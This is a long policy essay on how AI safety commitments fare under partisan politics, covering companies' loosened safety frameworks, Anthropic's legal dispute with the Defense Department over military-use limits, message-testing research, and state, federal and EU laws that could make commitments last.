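Some advocates want to keep AI safety out of party politics and cite the histories of ozone protection and gun control, but neither shows that advocates can keep an issue neutral by behaving carefully. Both parties agreed to protect the ozone layer in the 1980s, and American chemical companies supported the ozone treaty partly because they expected to sell substitutes, as they later did with HFCs. Gun control became much more partisan because an organized group of activists who opposed restrictions took over the National Rifle Association in 1977. If a similar group gained control of a party's AI policy, the neutrality of safety advocates might make little difference.

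Others accept that AI safety is political but warn against attaching unrelated causes to it. An advocate would argue for testing laws and treaties, for example, but not comment on immigration or housing. Supporters say that climate activists lost conservatives by taking up every progressive cause. That is at best a partial explanation, since conservatives also objected to the cost of climate policy and perhaps to Democratic leaders' messages about climate change itself.

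The light-bulb experiment and the Stanford Internet Observatory better support the advice to drop other causes. In both cases, a politically coded cause seems to have hurt something less divisive, first an energy-saving bulb and then a lab that also worked on child safety. But many Democrats care about bias and may be less willing to support a law that leaves it out.

By contrast, garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that advocates should welcome partisan champions, because a politician who adopts a popular cause gains support without making the cause less popular. According to the post, Trump is the person most able to stop or slow AI development, and he is likely to act only if the issue becomes much more prominent. Many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan, so advocates need them. In the same post, garrison also favors funding right-wing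 groups that work on AI risk.

The evidence in the post is mixed. The post says that Trump retreated on tariffs, and on his deployment of federal agents to Minneapolis, after fierce criticism from opponents. These cases suggest that partisan attacks don't necessarily harden a president's position, but Trump also faced other pressures. For example, financial markets fell sharply before he paused many of his tariffs in April 2025. The post also says that many right-wing users agreed when Sanders criticized Flock, a company that makes license-plate cameras. But people who reply on social media aren't a representative sample, and many conservatives already disliked government surveillance.

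School vaccine requirements were popular, but they lost much of their Republican support during the pandemic. However, Flores and colleagues found that pandemic plans lost only a little support when a rival party sponsored them. An AI testing requirement that starts with the support of two-thirds of Republicans could probably survive a loss of that size.

The disagreement is partly about time. A partisan champion may be the best way to get action from Trump in the next two years, especially if advocates think the greatest danger will come by then. But a law that has to last through several administrations needs defenders in both parties, and a campaign designed to make one party look bad is likely to drive some of them away.

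## Which of the AI companies' own commitments have held under political pressure?

AI companies have also written safety rules for themselves, which no president can revoke. The most detailed are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Companies also set usage policies and sign contracts that limit what customers may do with their models.

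All three companies have loosened at least one promise since January 2025.

| Promise | Earlier version | Later version | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in AI, amid global competition |
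| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | No condition about competitors | Adopting some precautions may depend on whether other developers do the same | Some precautions do little good unless everyone takes them |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Tracks four dangers, including persuasion | Tracks three, without persuasion | Persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | A "minor revision" |
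| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Pause training if safety measures fall behind | No general duty to pause, but regular safety goals and risk reports | A company that pauses alone may leave less careful ones in front |

All these changes came after Donald Trump returned to office, but the timing doesn't show he caused them. The companies were also competing harder with one another and learning which of their early rules worked.

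### Weapons and persuasion

Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. It dropped the pledge two weeks after Trump's second inauguration. Political pressure is a plausible cause, since Google was fighting federal antitrust cases and had reason to want good relations with the new administration.

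But AI companies had begun moving toward military work while Joe Biden was president. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to US defense agencies that November. Google had held part of a large Pentagon cloud contract since 2022. Competition for defense work therefore explains the change at least as well as Trump's return does, though the election may have made the announcement easier.

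OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, which includes political propaganda, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other means, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

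Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that even if society needs to respond, the company must respond too. The old framework's highest level of concern for persuasion was a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests, which seems like a severe risk.

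The political explanation is that work on election propaganda had become a Republican target, and the administration was closing the federal offices that did it. A commercial and technical explanation has more direct evidence. In February 2025 OpenAI withheld the model behind its "deep research" tool from outside developers while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. Under the old framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" on any tracked danger after safeguards, so it might eventually have been unable to sell a good writing assistant.

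Google DeepMind also moved in the opposite direction under the same president, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. If federal pressure had made the subject too risky for AI companies, Google would have had the same reason to avoid it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind had introduced a similar condition two months earlier, so two of the three leading frameworks now depended partly on what other companies did.

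### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. The company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. The pledge had made more sense when the company expected other developers to adopt similar rules, or governments to require them.

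There was also a technical problem, because a pause that depends on a model crossing a threshold is hard to enforce when nobody can tell whether it has. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgments than it liked.

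Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps, reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of some of those reports. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only when it has a clear lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. An April 2026 revision tightened outside review by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, request reviews and approve the reviewers. Another revision confirmed that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, which was already true and does not commit it to pausing.

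According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

The new policy took effect on the same day that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses of its models. The ultimatum is unlikely to have prompted the change, because a complete rewrite must already have been under way, and Hegseth's demand concerned what the military could do with existing models, which the pause pledge didn't cover. Politics probably influenced the policy more gradually. Trump's administration had opposed new AI regulation for a year, which made it less likely that a law would bind Anthropic's competitors.

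In the smaller change of May 2025, Anthropic appears to have adjusted a standard it was about to have to meet. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its third safety level, with stronger security and filters against help with weapons. It hadn't established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule that out. Anthropic narrowed one requirement but kept the main promise when keeping it cost money.

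### Do companies do what they promised?

A company can also fail to keep its promises without changing them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric and only public evidence to score 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration. The average score was just over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

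Those zeros may exaggerate the problem, because a company that says little about its security gets a low score even if its security is good. Some secrecy about defenses is reasonable, but companies can more easily drop a promise without anyone noticing when outsiders can't check it, whoever is president.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded what companies had promised rather than what they did. It compared twelve frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best part of every framework would have scored only 52 percent. Most frameworks didn't specify the level of danger at which development would stop. A company might therefore follow its framework fully and still not keep its models safe.

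Neither study compares the same companies before and after the change of president. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, comes a little closer with a panel of experts who graded companies' safety practices in July and December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
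| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |

These grades show no sign of a general retreat during Trump's first year back in office, but both rounds of grading came after he returned, and the panel changed its criteria slightly between them.

Individual lapses can be easier to interpret than scores, and the following ones can all be explained without politics. Google had promised to publish safety information with major new models, but in March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the first report on it. The company called the early version experimental. Anthropic's review of its own first year, published in October 2024, found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of others. Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

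### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department differs because officials openly demanded that a company give up particular safeguards. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and assist offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

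The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons for its limits on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable to select and kill targets on its own. It also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or switch off a model once the military had it, so both limits existed only as written terms.

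In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar language into every contract for AI services, in a memo that rejected "utopian idealism". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. On 26 February, Dario Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

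The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling". He declared it a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, including work unrelated to defense.

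Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions or doubts, and the company estimated that the sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Yet Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the formal designation, was still negotiating on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed it, and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

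### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| Government action | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Federal district court, California | Agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Federal district court, California | Unlawful |
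| Designation under an older defense procurement law | Federal district court, California | Unlawful |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain law | Federal appeals court, Washington | Lawful, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first three actions on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. The older law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which Michael's memo based largely on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

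The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the military's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

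Trump had appointed both judges in the majority. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was also a Republican appointee. At the hearing in May, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The government's best argument is about who should decide how the military operates. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, says a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said Anthropic had once suggested that officials could call the company to request an exception, which would work poorly in the middle of a battle. This is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude or a defense contractor from using it for unrelated work.

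On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that month that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling threatened every defense contractor. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Meanwhile, the military could keep Claude out of its systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had described plans to finish moving classified work to other models that autumn.

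### What the other companies did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the sanctions. It accepted the "all lawful" wording, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed protections "safety theater". OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and the company added more explicit language on surveillance a few days later. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI platform by the end of August.

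Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Trade associations that represent much of the technology industry also filed in support. OpenAI and Google still took the work, which limits how much protection a single company's refusal can provide.

### Did the party label weaken the limits or harden them?

Anthropic has kept the two restrictions that had been in its military terms from the start. Trump calling the company left-wing can't have caused its refusal to drop them, because Amodei had refused the day before. The label may have made a later retreat more embarrassing, though Michael's email suggests that both sides were still willing to compromise.

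Anthropic's limits stopped having any effect at the Pentagon once the military replaced Claude. In his January memo, Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" from every supplier, so Anthropic would probably have lost the contract even if nobody had called it woke. The label seems to have had more effect on how severely the government punished Anthropic than on whether the limits survived. A dispute over one department's contract became a government-wide ban, with penalties for companies that had no part in the dispute.

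Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't isolate the effect of politics. OpenAI claimed limits similar to Anthropic's and got a contract, and its president is a major donor to a pro-Trump committee. If the limits were equivalent, officials must have been reacting to the company rather than to its safeguards. But OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic refused, and the two companies' contracts may allow different things.

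People and groups outside the left also defended Anthropic against the label. The libertarian Cato Institute, the right-leaning technology group Foundation for American Innovation, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians all filed briefs on its side. Most of these supporters objected to the government's methods, and many may have no view on autonomous weapons, so they helped protect Anthropic's right to set limits more than the limits themselves. AFPI says it filed the only brief for the government in the Washington appeal.

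The administration remained open to working with Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed collaborating with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using the model. Four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the company signed Trump's voluntary safety accord.

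For nearly two years, Anthropic's limits were contract terms that few people had heard of, and they caused no recorded trouble. If Lin is right, the government punished the company for defending them in public. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to keep such limits quiet, but then customers and voters would not know the limits existed and could not defend them.

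## What can a lab do to make a safety commitment last?

A lab that wants a safety commitment to outlast a change of government can choose how to describe it and give others the power to enforce it. Anthropic did little of either with its two limits on military use. Few people had heard of the limits before the Pentagon objected, and nobody but Anthropic could enforce them.

### Arguing from the other side's values

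People who try to persuade political opponents usually argue from their own values. Researchers asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would win over conservatives, with a chance at a $50 bonus if it succeeded. About 74 percent appealed to values that liberals hold more strongly, such as fairness. Only 9 percent appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, which conservatives hold more strongly, and 34 percent contradicted those values.

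*Moral reframing* means arguing for the same policy by appealing to the audience's values. The same researchers found that reframed arguments were usually more persuasive to opponents, on subjects including health insurance and military spending. Much larger experiments on climate change have since found only small effects.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* describes a test of ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Most moved attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. A message about purity raised concern about climate change by about 2.5 points. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly, which is evidence against the idea that each side needs its own message. No message increased donations to environmental causes, and the one that most increased belief in climate change cut donations by about 4 points.

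*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. A message describing the country's natural wonders as pure and sacred raised a combined measure of donating and moving money out of banks that fund fossil fuels by 6 points overall and 7 points among Republicans, though the true figure for Republicans could be between 2 and 11. Most of the other messages had little effect on Republicans. A message about leaders of both parties celebrating a bill together was not the most effective on any of the main measures.

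Nobody knows how long such effects last. Only a quarter of the participants in that experiment answered a second survey two weeks later, too few to detect a lasting change. A smaller experiment on recycling found an effect among conservatives after 14 weeks. But a large experiment designed to confirm the earlier findings found that messages about loyalty, authority and purity did not narrow the political divide on the environment.

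The two sides' values may also differ less than the theory assumes. In three experiments with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues found that most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. Matching a climate message to each person's own top value helped modestly.

Conversation may work better than a written message. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* describes an experiment in which 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood talked with 1,034 voters about abortion, listened for each person's values and based their arguments on them. The conversations greatly increased interest in taking action and may have changed some policy views. A lab could talk this way with a few dozen legislators, but it could hardly do so with the whole electorate.

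Changing the messenger doesn't reliably help either. In *Full of Hot Air?*, Zhou (2016) gave Republicans arguments for climate action based on economics, national security, justice or natural disasters, attributed to either a Democrat or a Republican. The Republicans tended to reject arguments that went against their party's position, whatever the argument and whoever made it. Tesler's results on Republican leaders were more encouraging, but that experiment asked people to imagine many leaders agreeing, which is a much stronger signal than one name on one message. Climate had also been a party issue for years by 2016, so a Republican endorsement might do more for AI testing, on which the parties' voters still mostly agree.

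### Safety, security, children and China

Tests of messages about AI are newer, and organizations that want more regulation ran several of them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talk of human extinction rarely moves people to act. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that helped write it, says the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found those about risks to jobs and children most promising.

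*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case. It cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. That drop is hard to reconcile with American polls from September 2026, which found widespread fear of catastrophe. The hacking incidents that year may have made the danger easier to imagine.

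Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) also found widespread concern about children's education and development. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get control of computer chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that American rules wouldn't bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. An optimistic script did badly because people didn't believe its claims about medical progress.

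A message about protecting children could mislead people about what a lab is promising. It suits rules for chatbots that talk to teenagers, but has little to do with whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. A lab that used it to defend testing models for weapons risks might win support for the chatbot rules instead.

"Security" fits weapons and hacking much better, and the federal testing institute kept working for some time after it dropped "safety" from its name. But opponents of regulation use the word too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies, including Google, presented AI as a contest with China. It argues that equating leadership in AI with national security makes almost any rule look like help for an enemy.

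Polls suggest that warnings about falling behind China weaken support for AI rules without reversing it. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Mentioning that China might take the lead reduced that support, but rapid development remained a minority choice. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters would accept stricter rules even if the United States fell behind, though Republicans were more reluctant than Democrats. In a University of Maryland survey, between 77 and 84 percent of people found arguments for regulation convincing, including the argument that preventing serious harm is better than reacting to it.

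These tests compare arguments rather than sponsors. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* removed the speakers' names from the quotations it tested, to keep reactions unbiased. So a lab can't learn from the results whether "security" would still appeal to Republicans after Democrats had used it for two years.

Careful wording can still keep a commitment from picking up an unnecessary political association, like the one the environmental sticker gave the light bulb. *More than scientists* cites research in which people who dismissed climate change responded well to messages about local impacts that never mentioned climate. Moral language is risky because it can turn a practical question into a matter of conviction on which people won't compromise. "We test whether the model can help make a biological weapon" is probably safer than either a moral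 appeal or the phrase "responsible AI". But a lab can stop running the tests and still leave that sentence on its website for years.

### Giving other people a say

Outsiders can make a commitment harder to drop, and the options differ mainly in who can end them and what that person loses.

| Mechanism | Who could undo it | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable threshold | The company | A visible change to a published number |
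| Separate document for catastrophic risks | The company | Low, unless something else refers to the document |
| Outside audit | The company, by changing the auditor or the scope | Suspicion, if it has to announce the change |
| Board duty | Directors or controlling shareholders | A recorded vote, and sometimes a legal dispute |
| Customer contract | The company and customer together, or either one at renewal | Damages or lost sales |
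| Insurance | The insurer or the company, usually at yearly renewal | Lost premiums for the insurer, lost cover for the company |
| Technical standard | The standards body, or a company that stops following it | Lost certification and some customers |
| Endorsers from both parties | Each endorser | Embarrassment |
| Law in several jurisdictions | Each legislature, or Congress for the American states | A separate political fight in each place |

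A threshold works best when outsiders can see whether a company has crossed it. Everyone can see when a company starts selling a model, and the computation used in training is easy to measure. Anthropic, however, found it increasingly hard to tell whether a model was too capable at AI research.

Putting tests for weapons and hacking in their own document protects them if an administration attacks a company's rules on speech or bias. The separation may also make it easier to drop some parts and keep the rest, as Trump's officials proposed for the federal risk framework.

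A lab that pays its safety auditor can also replace it. Public companies in the United States can do the same with their accountants, but securities rules require them to tell investors within four business days when they change firms. A lab could promise the same disclosure for its safety auditor and let the departing firm publish its reasons for leaving. Auditors may also lobby to keep safety audits. EconoFact notes that the pollution-trading laws left behind experts in government who could pursue similar policies later, and an AI auditing industry could build a similar group of experts outside government.

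Board duties are stronger when someone outside the company can enforce them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions, including that it keep a safety committee with the power to halt a release. OpenAI can't drop that condition as easily as an ordinary policy. But directors still decide how to use the committee's power, and the attorneys general are elected politicians whose successors may care less about enforcing the condition.

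A lab can write a safety commitment into its contracts with customers. A hospital group, for example, might require that any new version of a model pass named tests before replacing the old one, and the lab would owe the group damages if it skipped them. Thousands of such contracts would be harder to undo than one, but a single very large customer can also press a lab to loosen its commitments, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "all lawful uses".

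Insurers have helped create safety standards before. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, and its mark still appears on household appliances. AI is a harder case because insurers have few past claims to learn from and a single failure could affect many customers at once. In late 2025 several large insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies.

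A president can't change or withdraw an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how to set up a process for managing AI risks, and outside firms can certify that an organization has done so. But the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so a lab can drop an important test and remain certified.

Endorsers from both parties make it harder to describe a commitment as one party's project, though they can't enforce it. According to the LessWrong post, a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that a bill needing 60 Senate votes also needs a case for AI safety that members of each party can explain to their own voters. He wants more organizations to make that case, in terms suited to different political audiences, because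 opponents can easily attack a cause backed by only a few closely connected groups. If he is right, a lab would do better to help several independent groups than to build a large one of its own.

### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, lets the state enforce a company's own safety framework. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework. They can change it, but within 30 days of a material change they must publish the new version and explain why. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Disputes over speech and bias therefore fall outside it.

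The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models.

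| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations | Much the same | Makers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework | Assess and reduce risks, send reports to the EU's AI Office, usually use outside evaluators |
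| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

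European rules have already limited what OpenAI can drop. The company removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, but that summer it signed the European code, which requires signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore still has to examine a closely related danger. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, though both remain subject to the AI Act. A company could avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose access to a very large market. The European law also faces political risks, since Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he dislikes.

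AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. All three states have Democratic governors, so the laws could come to be seen as Democratic. But AEI, a right-leaning think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The attempts to override the states

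Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call *preemption*. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed preemption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so those laws stay in force unless a court or Congress acts.

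Later proposals offered federal safeguards in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

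Leicht, who liked the draft, writes that it would also have strengthened and funded the federal testing center. But prominent safety groups opposed it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht explains that these groups expected a better offer later, and that their allies, including unions and child-safety campaigners, would never have given up state laws in exchange for a narrow law on advanced models. He concedes that the draft probably had no chance of passing.

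In July the same two representatives and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, backed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September Senate draft that went further. It would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the variety of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

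A federal statute would be harder to repeal than anything a lab can write. But if it replaced the state laws, a single agency could stop applying the safeguard, as FEMA did with its flood rule. A three-year freeze on state laws, if Congress passed one in 2027, would also last into 2030, past the next change of president. A lab that cares about durability should prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed. Supporting one would also be a fairly strong sign of good faith, because the lab would be giving up the single set of rules that most companies prefer.

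### One pledge, rewritten

Suppose a company has promised to "test our most capable models responsibly before release". It could keep that promise by running almost any test and ignoring the result. A more durable version might read like this:

> Before any customer gets access to a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, we will test whether it can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a major cyberattack, or escape our control. Annex A lists the tests and the results that would stop a release. An outside evaluator will have the model for at least 20 working days and will publish its own summary on the day of release. Only the board's safety committee can change Annex A. Stricter tests can start immediately, but looser ones need 60 days' public notice and do not apply to a model already in testing.

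The company also copies the pledge into its customer contracts and into the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it then broke the pledge, it could owe damages to customers and a fine to California. The 20 days and 60 days are illustrations, and the right numbers would depend on how long good tests take.

Suppose a hostile president closes the federal testing center and tells agencies to avoid companies with "ideological" safety rules. The pledge doesn't mention speech or bias, so that label fits it badly, but it may be applied anyway, as when Trump called Anthropic woke over limits on weapons and surveillance. The outside evaluator can keep working, but its tests may be worse without the government's classified knowledge of weapons. California can still enforce the framework. The administration can refuse to buy from the company, so the company has to decide in advance whether it can do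 without that revenue. If Congress also overrides the state law, only the contracts and the board's notice period remain.

A president who supports the safety commitment creates different problems. The White House might offer free federal testing, ask the company to add tests for discrimination and election falsehoods, and propose a ceremony to announce it all. Dismissing its private evaluator would save the company money but leave it with no outside evaluator if the next administration ended the federal program. The company could keep its private evaluator alongside the federal testers and put the new tests in a document separate from the commitment. It might also ask members of both parties to attend the ceremony, or politely skip it.

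The pledge is weakest in a commercial crisis, such as when a competitor releases a better model without outside testing and customers start to leave. The notice period keeps the rules in place for the model already in testing, but the committee can loosen them for the next one. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as a large developer. Because the pledge covers "any customer", the company can't call an early release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could still use the untested model internally, perhaps to help build its successor, because the pledge doesn't cover internal use. Covering internal use would make the pledge stronger but also much more expensive to keep.

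Customer contracts probably do the most to make a safety commitment last, since customers who are free to leave have some bargaining power. But many customers may want the new model quickly and agree to waive the promised safety test. A company close to running out of money might break its commitment however it is worded, which is one reason a law that also covered all its competitors would be more effective.

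### Neutral words, narrower content

Critics can fairly object that neutral wording changes what a company does as well as how it sounds. The voluntary accord of 2026, for example, left out bias. If companies keep moving politically awkward subjects into separate documents, those documents may be easy to abandon later. People treated unfairly by a lending or hiring program would have good reason to feel that advocates had traded away their protection.

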